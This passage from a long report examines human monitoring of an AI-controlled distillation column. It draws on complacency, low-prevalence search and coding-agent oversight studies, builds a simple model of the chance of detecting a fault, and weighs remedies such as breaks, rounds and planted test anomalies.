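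They then applied the model to results others had reported. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they should have, which fits the usual complacency explanation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, while growing complacency should have made it worse. The researchers therefore doubted that complacency caused the poor monitoring. People may instead have begun with a bad strategy for dividing their attention and still been improving it when the experiment ended.

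This is one model of one simulation, and it doesn't overturn the 1993 finding that people with steady automation missed more failures. But it weakens the claim that too much trust in the automation was the cause. A manager can better defend a standard for how often operators should look if it is set in advance from the plant's own fault list than if it is set after an incident.

### Does the word explain anything?

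Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and used complacency as their main example of a bad explanation. They called it a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things that researchers can measure, that no evidence can prove them false, and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

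After an accident, an investigator might conclude that the operator missed a leak because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed leak. This circular explanation would fit any miss by any operator, and it gives the plant nothing to fix. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker extended the complaint to the whole field, which they said treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove. They argued that systems function because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. An operator who skips a round of the AI-controlled column because a compressor elsewhere is running rough may be adapting in this way, but an observer counting missed rounds would record it as complacency.

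Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008, arguing that researchers can define and measure concepts such as mental workload and trust in automation, and that evidence supports them. The 1993 experiment helps their case against the second charge, because it would have undermined the idea if people with constant and variable automation had caught equal numbers of failures. The attention account goes further, since it predicts where people will look, which an eye tracker can show to be wrong.

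The reply works for experiments on complacency, where researchers create the conditions and compare groups. It works much less well when an accident report lists complacency as a finding, because there is only one miss and nothing to compare it with. In a plant, the word is useful if it refers to a measurement, such as how many times operators opened a trend compared with how many times the fault list requires. Without such a measurement, an investigator would do better to record what the operator looked at and when.

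### After the first failure

Once people have seen the automation fail, they should check it more. The best recent evidence on how long the extra checking lasts comes from people overseeing software agents, programs that write and change computer code on their own. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI systems. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing the task over after seeing that it did a good job. Another said that catching an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

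The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so the person could find the defect only by reading the code or thinking of a better test. In a billing task, for example, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

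A failed check here corresponds to a control room alarm, and a silent defect to a fault that triggers no alarm. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses for which they rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. It looks like the visible failure made people more careful, and a single correct task was enough to end that effect.

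The 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If people's extra care had simply worn off, the share of silent defects they fixed should have returned to about 39 percent, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks. Instead it fell to 9 percent. With a true rate of 39 percent, the chance of fixing one or none out of 11 is about 1 in 28. The six people may have been weaker programmers than the rest, or they may have drawn harder tasks, since the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. The immediate gain, from 39 to 50 percent, is also small enough to be chance.

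The 39 percent is also an imperfect baseline, because everyone did two rounds with the conditions in the same order. Half of the "before" cases came from the second round, after the person had already seen a visible failure in the first.

People improved more after the researchers showed them, between the rounds, the results for their first three programs, including defects they had missed. They fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They did not check more often, going beyond the required check in about 92 percent of cases in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but they were more likely to recognise a defect when their checks exposed it. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and some from suspicion of the experiment. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

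Extra checking after a failure could last longer in operators than in these programmers. A controller failure at a plant is rare and may lead to an investigation, a changed procedure and a story that crews tell for years, whereas the programmers' tasks took minutes and, as one of them said, felt low-stakes. On the other hand, the programmers started their next piece of work within minutes of a failure, while an operator may work hundreds of good shifts before the next failure. None of the studies here followed operators after a first controller failure, so it is not known whether their extra checking lasts for days or years.

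If extra checking is worth starting after a controller fails, it is worth keeping up for years, unless the engineers find and remove the cause. A common way to estimate a rare failure rate is to add half a failure to the number seen and divide by the time observed. For a controller with no failures in four years, this gives one failure every eight years. A failure at that point triples the estimated rate, to one every 2.7 years. For faults that do more harm the longer they last, the square-root formula then gives about 1.7 times as many checks. Another year without a failure would lower the estimate to one every 3.3 years, which justifies only about a tenth fewer checks.

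Operators may also do their extra checking in the wrong place. After a level sensor sticks, they will probably compare level sensors with second instruments for a while, but that failure would give them no reason to watch the feed valve.

### What complacency looks like in a control room

A supervisor might notice that operators open the AI-controlled column's screens less often, take longer to acknowledge its alarms, or write less about it in the log. A shift of attention would produce all three changes, but they can also have harmless causes or causes worse than complacency.

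Operators can be expected to visit the screens less often once the controller takes over the adjustments. Most of the old visits at Yokkaichi were to move a valve, so comparing the number of visits before and after the change will always seem to show complacency. A better comparison is between the number of visits after the change and how often the faults on the list need someone to look.

The log has fewer entries for the same reason, since operators don't record valve movements they no longer make. Entries about what someone noticed, such as "steam use up for the weather", are better evidence of attention, because operators still have reason to write them when the AI controller is running.

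Slow acknowledgement of an alarm has the most explanations other than complacency. The operator may be sleepy, on the phone, out of practice with that alarm, or tired of one that keeps going off for no reason. It also provides little information about silent faults, which have no alarm to acknowledge.

| Sign | Other possible causes | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer visits to the AI-controlled column's screens | No adjustments left to make; a new overview screen that shows the same values; a problem elsewhere | Visits to a similar column that operators still adjust by hand |
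| Slower acknowledgement of its alarms | Sleepiness; distraction; a faulty alarm that keeps sounding | Alarms from other equipment in the same hours |
| Shorter log entries | Fewer actions to record; software that records them automatically | Entries about observations, leaving out actions |
| Checks that cover the same few readings each time | A fixed checklist; readings that do cover the likely faults | The fault list, to see which faults those readings would reveal |

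Where and when a sign appears gives some indication of its cause. Sleepiness should affect monitoring of every screen and be worst late at night. A vigilance decrement should ease after a break. Complacency should reduce monitoring of the automated column only, at 10:00 as well as at 04:30. An operator who watches the hand-controlled columns closely but has not opened the AI-controlled column's trends all day fits the complacency pattern well. This test can still mislead, because a sensible operator will also look less at the column that needs less attention.

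Counts of clicks or messages can overstate how well people monitor. In the coding study, people went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, so such a count would have made nearly everyone look careful. In 23 of the 65, they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 40, they tested something relevant to the task. Of those 40 tests, 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect, and people recognised it in 30.

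The people who found the defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed them. They also spent more of that time without typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Typing speed, cursor distance, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did not do so reliably. A control-room system that raised an alert whenever the operator stopped touching the mouse might therefore interrupt someone who was thinking hard about an unusual valve position.

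Asking operators how confident they are will not reveal complacency, because confidence stayed high whether or not people had found the defect. Asking how thoroughly they checked was more informative, but only when the researchers compared each person's answers with one another. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. A supervisor could ask the same question at the end of each shift and look for a drop from an operator's usual answer.

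The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned during the 35-day run to ask if they could stop the AI were evidently watching it closely, but those were its first weeks. A plant could log such calls as a simple indicator of attention and check whether they stop after a year. If they do, operators may have stopped looking, or they may have learned what the controller does and no longer find it odd. Screen records from the same months would help show which.

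Neither the 1993 simulation nor the coding study gives a percentage that a manager could deduct for complacency, because the effect depends on the competing work and on how often the faults need checking. It is better to count how often operators check. If they open the steam trend in 30 percent of shifts on the AI-controlled column and in 60 percent on a similar hand-controlled one, the plant can use the 30 percent directly to estimate how likely they are to see a fault. It should not make a further deduction for looking away from the screens in general, because the count already includes those times.

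## Estimating detection when an AI controller runs the plant

An AI controller gives the operator fewer reasons to look at the column and little reason to expect trouble. The allowances for time on watch, night work and complacency cover part of this. Rare faults need a separate allowance, because people often miss things that rarely appear, even when they are rested and looking at the right display.

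### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport screeners search X-rays of bags for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, in mammograms and in road scenes. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when 10 percent or fewer of the images contain one.

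Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1 to 30 percent of images contained a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications did not give enough data.

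The size of the shift depends on what people learn about their errors. When researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, the shift was about one standard deviation larger, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 1.9. In some studies, including one on spotting road hazards and one on spotting cancerous blood cells, rarity reliably made people more cautious only if they received feedback. When people sorted items into categories without feedback, the shift went the other way, and they stretched a category to include more borderline items as it became rarer.

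Operators usually hear about their false reports but not about the faults they missed. Experimenters have made searchers more willing to report by telling them they missed more than they had. Feedback mostly about false reports could therefore make operators more reluctant to report, but none of these studies tested that.

### Caution, early stopping and mind wandering

Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that a searcher has one threshold for how much evidence they need to identify an item as the target and another for how long they search before giving up. An operator who has become stricter about evidence might see that a feed valve is unusually far open and attribute it to cold weather. An operator who gives up early might check only three of eight trends and never see the valve.

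Most of the evidence points to caution rather than giving up early. People who gave up early would miss targets they had never looked at, which should lower their measured sensitivity, as lapses do, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also concludes in favor of caution for displays that change during a search, which are closer to a control room than still images. However, eye-tracking studies have found that people often never look directly at the rare targets they miss, and that they also wrongly dismiss more of the ones they do look at.

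In some tasks, people miss rare targets partly because they press the "absent" key so often that they may press it before they have finished checking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people rarely miss rare targets if they can correct a hasty answer. This habit should matter little in a control room, where nobody presses a key to confirm that a reading is normal.

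Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 online searches for a coloured T among L shapes. The T appeared in a tenth of the displays for some people and in half for the rest. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, target rarity explained little more after accounting for mind wandering.

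Dewis and colleagues think rarity makes people's minds wander and also has some direct effect. Their results cannot show that mind wandering caused the misses, because they did not control when it happened. One target in ten is also still common compared with plant faults. They gave no feedback, and the shift towards caution is smaller without it, so mind wandering may have explained more of the misses than it would have with feedback. Control rooms are more like that than like a laboratory where people see a score after every image.

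### From one image in a hundred to one fault a year

Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5 percent of the images. Cancer screening in practice falls below this range, with three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The operator who finds one silent anomaly in about 96,000 readings faces a rate of 0.001 percent, hundreds of times lower than in cancer screening.

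How much worse detection gets at that rate depends on how the effect grows as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues estimated that the criterion shifts by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how often targets appear. If this held all the way down, going from 1 percent to 0.001 percent would add only about 0.05 to a shift of nearly 2. But the shift might instead depend on how many times rarer targets become. Targets become 50 times rarer between 50 percent and 1 percent, and a thousand times rarer between 1 percent and 0.001 percent, so most of the effect would then lie beyond the range that researchers have tested. Caruso and colleagues point to just one study, by Mitroff and Biggs, that used rates as low as those in critical real-world searches.

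A plant fault usually stays on the screen and grows, so an operator has more chances to catch it than a baggage screener has with one bag. But the screener must give an answer for every bag and knows what a weapon looks like, while an operator can go a whole shift without opening the relevant trend and may never have seen the fault before.

A manager could start from Wolfe's figures and assume that an operator who looks directly at a rare sign recognises it 70 percent of the time instead of 93 percent. The 70 percent figure is probably too high for unfamiliar faults.

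### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

None of these search experiments involved an AI controller. The closest to direct evidence is a study of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of chemical engineering students who had on-screen procedures for handling alarms. One group also had an AI adviser that named the cause of a failure, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and suggested a valve setting or other value. The students still made every change themselves. The paper reports 47 participants in total but groups of 23 and 25, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

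Each student worked through three problems lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the student had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, the cooling system failed, alarms flooded in, and the student had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator fixed the cause.

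Students with the adviser responded faster, made more accurate adjustments and had fewer alarms. They also rated their workload lower on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. However, the two groups' plants ended up in about the same condition. During the alarm flood, the advised students became less accurate and their workload rose. Abbas and colleagues report the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is hard to tell which could be due to chance.

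The results on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next, are harder to interpret. The researchers measured it with two sets of questions, and the advised students scored lower on both. The discussion section therefore concludes that their awareness was lower, but the abstract and conclusion state that it increased.

One of the two scores, from the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), may be misleading. SART normally calculates awareness as a person's understanding minus the gap between the demands on their attention and the attention they have to give. The formula printed in the paper includes only that gap, demand minus supply. If the researchers used it as printed, a lower score means a lighter load, which would normally count as better awareness. The other score, from questions about monitoring, planning and intervention,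 does not have this problem, so awareness may still have declined.

The students' on-screen behaviour is also ambiguous. The advised students opened fewer mimics, the diagrams that show each part of the plant, and looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues took the drop in mimic use as a sign that the adviser had made the job simpler. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a related paper on the same simulator, treats opening more mimics than a task requires as a possible sign of good awareness. Both readings make sense, because a student who knows the cause has no need to search for it, but one who opens fewer diagrams is also less likely to come across a second fault.

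The experiment cannot show whether people would have missed a second fault, because it did not include a silent one. Amazu and colleagues report that the fault began 60 seconds into the tank problems, so students did not have to stay watchful through a quiet spell. Abbas and colleagues also treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible response, so relying on them could do little harm. The experiment is good evidence that advice helps people deal with a known problem, but it does not show whether they would notice when the AI is wrong.

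### Detection under closed-loop control

A limited search that included work from 2026 found no study that counted how many faults operators notice while an AI controller runs a plant without their approval. Such studies may exist, particularly inside companies, but a manager cannot currently look up a detection rate for this job.

*Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation* (Ramos, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) proposes an experiment that comes closer. The operator would watch a simulated refinery steam system in which automation keeps a boiler drum about half full of water. Everything works for a while, so that the operator comes to trust it. Then the water level starts to fall, as if from a leak, and the alarm fails to sound. The level display stays correct, so an attentive operator can still see the drop and open the water valve.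 The researchers would record how long the operator took to do this and whether they chose the right valve.

The paper describes a planned study and gives no results. The simulated plant uses ordinary control loops, and its fault would be easier to see than one concealed by an AI controller because the water level visibly falls. The study would still measure the missing quantity, the share of operators who catch a silent failure after a period of reliable running.

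### Building the estimate

Without a measured rate, a manager can estimate one from its parts. To catch a silent fault, an operator must be alert, must look at the right display while there is still time to act, and must recognise that something is wrong and report it:

chance of detection = A × (1 − e^(−rT)) × R

A is the chance that the operator is alert, and R is the chance that they recognise and report the fault when they look. The middle term is the chance that they look in time, assuming that looks come at random at a rate of r per hour and that the fault stays catchable for T hours. The chance of no look in that time is e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rT).

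T is the time from when the fault first shows on the display until it is too late to act. If a fault does damage 50 minutes after it first shows and the remedy takes 20 minutes, T is 30 minutes.

Suppose two operators face a fault of that kind, using invented figures for illustration. The first looks at the column four times an hour, recognises nine faults in ten, and is alert 98 percent of the time. Then rT is 2, the chance of looking in time is 0.86, and the chance of detection is 0.98 × 0.86 × 0.9, or 0.76. The second looks once an hour, recognises seven faults in ten, and is alert 85 percent of the time. This operator's chance of looking in time is 0.39, and the chance of detection is 0.23.

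| Time available | 4 looks an hour, recognition 0.9, alertness 0.98 | 1 look an hour, recognition 0.7, alertness 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 6 hours | 0.88 | 0.59 |

With six hours available, an operator who looks at the display even once an hour has a 0.998 chance of seeing it in time. Nearly all misses therefore come from failures of recognition or alertness.

The next table takes the less attentive operator and improves one input at a time to the level of the better one.

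| Change | Half an hour available | 6 hours available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 4 looks an hour instead of 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Recognition 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Alertness 0.98 instead of 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Detection of the fast fault depends mostly on the number of looks, and raising that number more than doubles detection. Extra looks add almost nothing for the slow fault, where recognition matters most. Recognition starts to matter more than the number of looks at an average of about three looks in the time available, when the chance of at least one look reaches 95 percent. For a stuck level sensor that someone must notice within two hours, that is about three looks every two hours.

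Plants can measure some inputs much more confidently than others. Screen records show how often operators open a trend, which gives r and already includes any complacency in how often they check. The time available comes from the fault list. Recognition is the hardest input to estimate, because none of the studies counted how many experienced operators recognised a realistic silent fault. An estimate for a slow fault is therefore little more than the manager's guess about recognition, reduced slightly for alertness. If recognition could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a plant should report a range about that wide.

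### When the inputs depend on one another

The formula multiplies its parts as if they were independent, but a sleepy operator both looks less often and understands less of what they see, so entering the night-work allowance can count the same loss twice. The suggestion to halve detection of brief signs between about 03:00 and 07:00 came from a test of the whole task, so it already includes reduced looking and recognition. A manager who uses it should halve the daytime result and leave the separate inputs unchanged. A plant that has measured looks and recognition separately for nights should calculate night detection separately, then average the day and night results.

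The formula also assumes that the operator is either alert or inattentive for the whole period. That is reasonable for half an hour, but few people are inattentive for six hours without a break. If the operator in the poorer case is instead inattentive for 15 percent of the time in short spells, the looks fall from 1 an hour to 0.85. The chance of catching the six-hour fault then rises from 0.59 to 0.70, while the chance for the half-hour fault rises only from 0.23 to 0.24.

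Whether a second look helps is also a matter of judgement. The formula assumes the operator has one chance to recognise the fault, however many times they look. If each look were a fresh chance, the rate of successful looks would be r × R, and the operator in the poorer case would catch the six-hour fault 84 percent of the time instead of 59. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same faint ones again. The higher figure therefore suits an obvious sign, such as a reading frozen at an impossible value, while the lower one is safer for a valve that is slightly too far open, particularly if the operator has already thought of an explanation for it.

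Operators don't really look at random times either, as the formula assumes they do. An operator who checks at exact intervals does better than the formula predicts, because every gap is the same length. Checks every 15 minutes, like the old adjustment rounds at Yokkaichi, make it certain that someone looks within half an hour, while the formula gives an 86 percent chance. An operator whose looks are bunched does worse, for example by opening a trend four times in ten minutes and then ignoring it for the rest of the hour. Screen records would show which pattern a plant has, but an average number of looks per shift would not.

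### Total risk

A plant with an AI controller could be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of the faults, as long as the controller prevents enough of them. The number of missed faults a year is the number that arise multiplied by the chance of missing each one. Suppose operators performed like the better operator in the table when they adjusted the column by hand, and like the poorer one after the controller took over. They would then miss 77 percent of half-hour faults instead of 24 percent, so the controller would need to prevent more than two-thirds of those faults to keep the number of misses the same. For six-hour faults, where misses rise from 12 to 41 percent, it would need to prevent slightly more.

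A controller is more likely to achieve this for some faults than for others. It can prevent many faults that come from manual control, such as a late response to a rainstorm. It doesn't stop a sensor from sticking or a pipe from leaking, and it can cause new faults by choosing bad settings. The table gives an example for half-hour faults, again with invented frequencies.

| Fault | By hand: a year | By hand: missed | AI controller: a year | AI controller: missed |
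|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or wrong valve adjustment by an operator | 10 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stuck sensor, leak or other equipment fault | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Bad setting chosen by the controller | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Total | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The AI controller roughly halves the total number of missed faults but triples the number of missed equipment faults. If every miss did the same harm, the plant would be better off with the controller. If missing an equipment fault or a bad controller setting does more than about four times as much harm as missing a wrong adjustment, the plant is worse off. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the expected annual harm nearly quadruples.

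Ramos and colleagues note that human error contributed to the explosions on two offshore oil installations, Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, and to a 2005 fire at a refinery in Texas City. Supporters of automation can cite these accidents, but human error includes failing to notice or act on a warning as well as opening the wrong valve, and automation could make missed or ignored warnings more common.

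The published accounts don't count equipment faults, so the comparison is unsettled for any real plant, including the ENEOS column. In the invented example, operators controlling the column by hand missed 0.12 equipment faults a year. To show from operating experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate under the AI controller was no higher, the plant would need about 25 years without a miss on one column, or about four years without a miss on six. It would also have to find out about every miss, which is unlikely when nobody noticed the fault.

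## Choosing remedies and testing them

A remedy helps most when it improves whatever limits detection of a particular fault. In the earlier estimates, the chance of catching a fault more than doubled with more frequent looks when operators had half an hour to catch it. More frequent looks made almost no difference when they had six hours, where recognition mattered most. Managers can therefore sort remedies by whether they keep operators alert, get them to look, or help them recognise what they see. Engineers can also change the plant so that it depends less on anyone watching.

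### Keeping the operator alert

Rest breaks have the best laboratory support. Mackworth found that half an hour's rest restored his observers, and Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tested shorter breaks for the US Army. They ran 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees, who sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps light one after another, about four a second. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, and the trainee had to press a button. In one experiment, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, while 20 others left the booth for ten minutes after the first and second half-hours. Detection stayed almost constant in the group with breaks and fell markedly in the other, whether signals came 24 or six times an hour.

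Events at a quiet console come much more slowly than four lamps a second, and short turns may matter most on busy displays. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which baggage screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to spot targets over three hours, and the researchers suggested limiting the duty to an hour.

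Ten minutes' rest after every half-hour would mean 18 breaks and 36 handovers in a twelve-hour shift. A relief operator would have to cover three hours of each shift, costing about $110,000 a year for each console at $50 an hour. The plant would recover perhaps a tenth of its detection of brief signs and almost none of its detection of slow faults. The handovers also carry a risk, because the relief operator doesn't know the feed valve's position an hour ago. An hourly break, or a swap between the console and a round of the plant, costs less and is easier to justify.

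Breaks do little for someone who has been awake for 20 hours, but a nap before the shift might help. The operator in the three-process example wakes at 07:00 and is at the console at 04:30 the next morning. If they also sleep from 18:00 to 20:00, and recover at the model's slower rate of 0.8 points an hour, their alertness at 04:30 is 6.9 instead of 5.3. The formula from the 30-minute vigilance test predicts that they will detect 53 percent of signals instead of 44 percent. A half-hour nap during the shift adds only 0.4 points, which corresponds to less than one extra detection per 32 signals. The model may underestimate the benefit of short naps, since *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites studies in which brief naps helped aircrews. Naps on shift require a second qualified person at the console, and an operator woken by an alarm may be confused for several minutes.

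Bright light in the evening and early night can move the body clock later. In the model, a three-hour delay would raise alertness by 0.9 points at 04:30, but the gain would be gone by 06:15. The operator would also have to move the clock back for days off. Caffeine is cheap and reduces the vigilance decrement in laboratory tests, but taken late in the night it can further shorten an already short daytime sleep. None of the trials described here tested whether light or caffeine helps operators notice plant faults.

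The benefit of adding a second person depends on what the two people do. Bergum and Lehr put some trainees in the booth in pairs. Pairs who could discuss the signals kept a high joint detection rate for 90 minutes. Trainees in pairs who could chat about anything except the signals individually did not do statistically significantly better than people working alone.

Partners' scores were also strongly correlated, at 0.71 in one experiment and 0.77 in another, although the researchers had paired them at random. Some pairs apparently kept each other attentive and others didn't. This correlation need not make a second person much less useful. If two people each notice 60 percent of faults and miss them independently, at least one of them notices 84 percent. If both partners notice 80 percent in half the pairs and 40 percent in the other half, pairs still notice 80 percent on average. The larger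 danger is that both partners make the same mistake, such as blaming a valve position on the weather, in which case the second person adds nothing.

Other studies disagree about the value of monitoring in pairs. *Vigilance and Target Detection* finds the evidence too mixed to recommend team monitoring, and cites one experiment in which teams did worse than lone observers. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), MITRE's review of vigilance research, mentions midair collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to keep watch. At $50 an hour, a second post staffed around the clock costs about $440,000 a year, so a plant should want better evidence before adding one for vigilance alone.

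Visits from a supervisor are cheaper. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out any signals the trainee missed. The supervised group detected more signals throughout, whichever man visited. But the visitor always stayed until a signal had occurred, so he was in the booth for at least four of the 27 signals. If trainees caught every signal while he watched and 60 percent otherwise, this alone would raise their average detection rate by about six percentage points. Supervisors in a plant also can't point out a missed leak unless someone has discovered it.

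### Getting the operator to look

Required rounds are the most direct way to make operators look more often, because a fixed schedule doesn't leave looking to chance. The less attentive operator in the earlier estimate looks once an hour at random times and catches 23 percent of the faults that must be caught within half an hour. With a round every half-hour, that operator would always look in time, and detection would rise to 60 percent, the limit set by alertness and recognition. Checking two trends per round, at a minute each, would take 48 minutes of a twelve-hour shift. Checking every trend in the control room would take up most of the shift, and operators would rush the rounds.

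Rounds fail when people copy numbers without thinking about them, as Bainbridge expected with written logs. A better log entry requires a comparison, such as how far the feed valve has moved since the start of the shift and what would explain the change. Supervisors can check some entries against the plant's stored data. No trial described here has compared operators with and without such rounds, so the gain from 23 to 60 percent is a calculated estimate.

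Side work can also bring operators back to the display, and Jensen's ratings from a nuclear plant suggest that it keeps them more alert late at night. It helps them detect faults only if it involves the instruments that would reveal those faults. Gawron cites a radar study in which irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect real ones. Comparing a tank's inflow with its outflow, or one sensor with its neighbour, would expose several of the silent faults on the sample list. Managers will be tempted to assign pending paperwork instead.

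Operators can also take back a task that the automation normally does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation like that of the 1993 complacency study, with automation monitoring the engines. Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only the people whose monitoring had been poor did so. Both groups then detected significantly more automation failures than people who never took the task back.

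The sessions ended about 40 minutes after the automation resumed, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts a week. Its participants also saw repeated failures. The nearest equivalent in a plant would be an hour of manual control each week on the AI-controlled column. If manual control uses two-thirds more steam, as the ENEOS figures imply, the hour would add about 0.4 percent to the column's steam bill. With five crews taking turns, each would get about ten hours of practice a year. That might be too little to keep skills fresh, and the column is more likely to produce off-specification product under manual control.

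Operators and regulators disagree about reading, phones and similar activities on quiet shifts. The case for banning them rests on the MIT simulation, where people without distractions cleared more alarms. The case for allowing them is that a bored operator at 04:30 may fall asleep. Both sides could be right, because a distraction could make operators miss more short faults but catch more long ones. Suppose a sleepy operator is alert 85 percent of the time, looks at the column four times an hour and recognises 70 percent of faults. If a book keeps them alert 95 percent of the time but makes them look half as often, their chance of catching a half-hour fault falls from 51 to 42 percent, while their chance of catching a six-hour fault rises from 59 to 66 percent.

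These figures are invented, and no study here measured both effects in the same people. The MIT experiment did not test people at the low point of the night. Conversation did no detectable harm to Bergum and Lehr's pairs, but a film gives the operator a reason not to look up. A sensible compromise for the small hours is to allow conversation and light reading between timed rounds, and to ban headphones and video. The timed rounds are essential because they stop reading from reducing the number of looks.

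### Helping the operator recognise a fault

Changing the display alone can improve recognition. In one experiment, Bergum and Lehr had half the trainees watch the ring of lamps and the other half watch a meter whose pointer normally stayed near zero. The same equipment generated the signals for both displays. Trainees detected 94.9 percent of the pointer's swings and 82.2 percent of the missing lamps.

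A control room display could show the feed valve's expected position, given the weather and production rate, beside its actual position. The operator would then not have to remember what is normal. Engineers must keep the expected value accurate, because an operator who trusts a wrong one will dismiss a real leak.

The evidence for feedback and training is less consistent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* finds considerable evidence that people do better after training that cues them to each signal or tells them their results. But when Bergum and Lehr lit a green lamp for each hit and a red one for each miss, 40 trainees with full or partial feedback did only slightly better than 20 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

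Feedback on one task may also do little to improve performance on another. In an experiment by Becker, Warm and Dember, described by Szalma (1997), training with feedback on a simultaneous task didn't carry over to a successive one, in which people rely on a remembered standard. Training on the successive task helped with the simultaneous one, but much less than direct practice did. Operators who practise spotting leaks on a display that shows normal ranges may therefore gain little when they use an older panel that doesn't.

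Training usually includes far more faults than real work does. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people trained with frequent signals continue to detect more afterwards, even when signals become rare. But frequent signals in training also create the false expectations described earlier, and Gawron reports that newly trained operators' detection falls less during a watch if signals are rare in training. A plant could use frequent faults to teach people what each one looks like, then run long, quiet simulator sessions to show them how often faults really occur.

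Paying people for detections is a poor remedy. Bergum and Lehr offered 20 trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected and deducted the same for each miss. The paid trainees outperformed an unpaid group for only the first 20 minutes. In a later session without pay, they did as well as the unpaid group for half an hour, then significantly worse for the last hour.

### Planted test anomalies

Inserting test anomalies makes feedback possible in a plant, because whoever inserts them knows when they appeared. The idea is older than airport baggage screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

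Artificial signals might help by making signals less rare, which should make observers less cautious about reporting them. They also remind observers what a signal looks like. In a two-hour experiment with 82 university students, true signals made up 2 percent of events and artificial ones 8 percent. Students detected more true signals when the artificial ones looked the same. Bergum and Lehr gave trainees six or 12 artificial signals an hour that were easy to tell from true ones, and these trainees did slightly worse than people who saw only true signals. Artificial signals that don't resemble faults apparently add work without improving detection.

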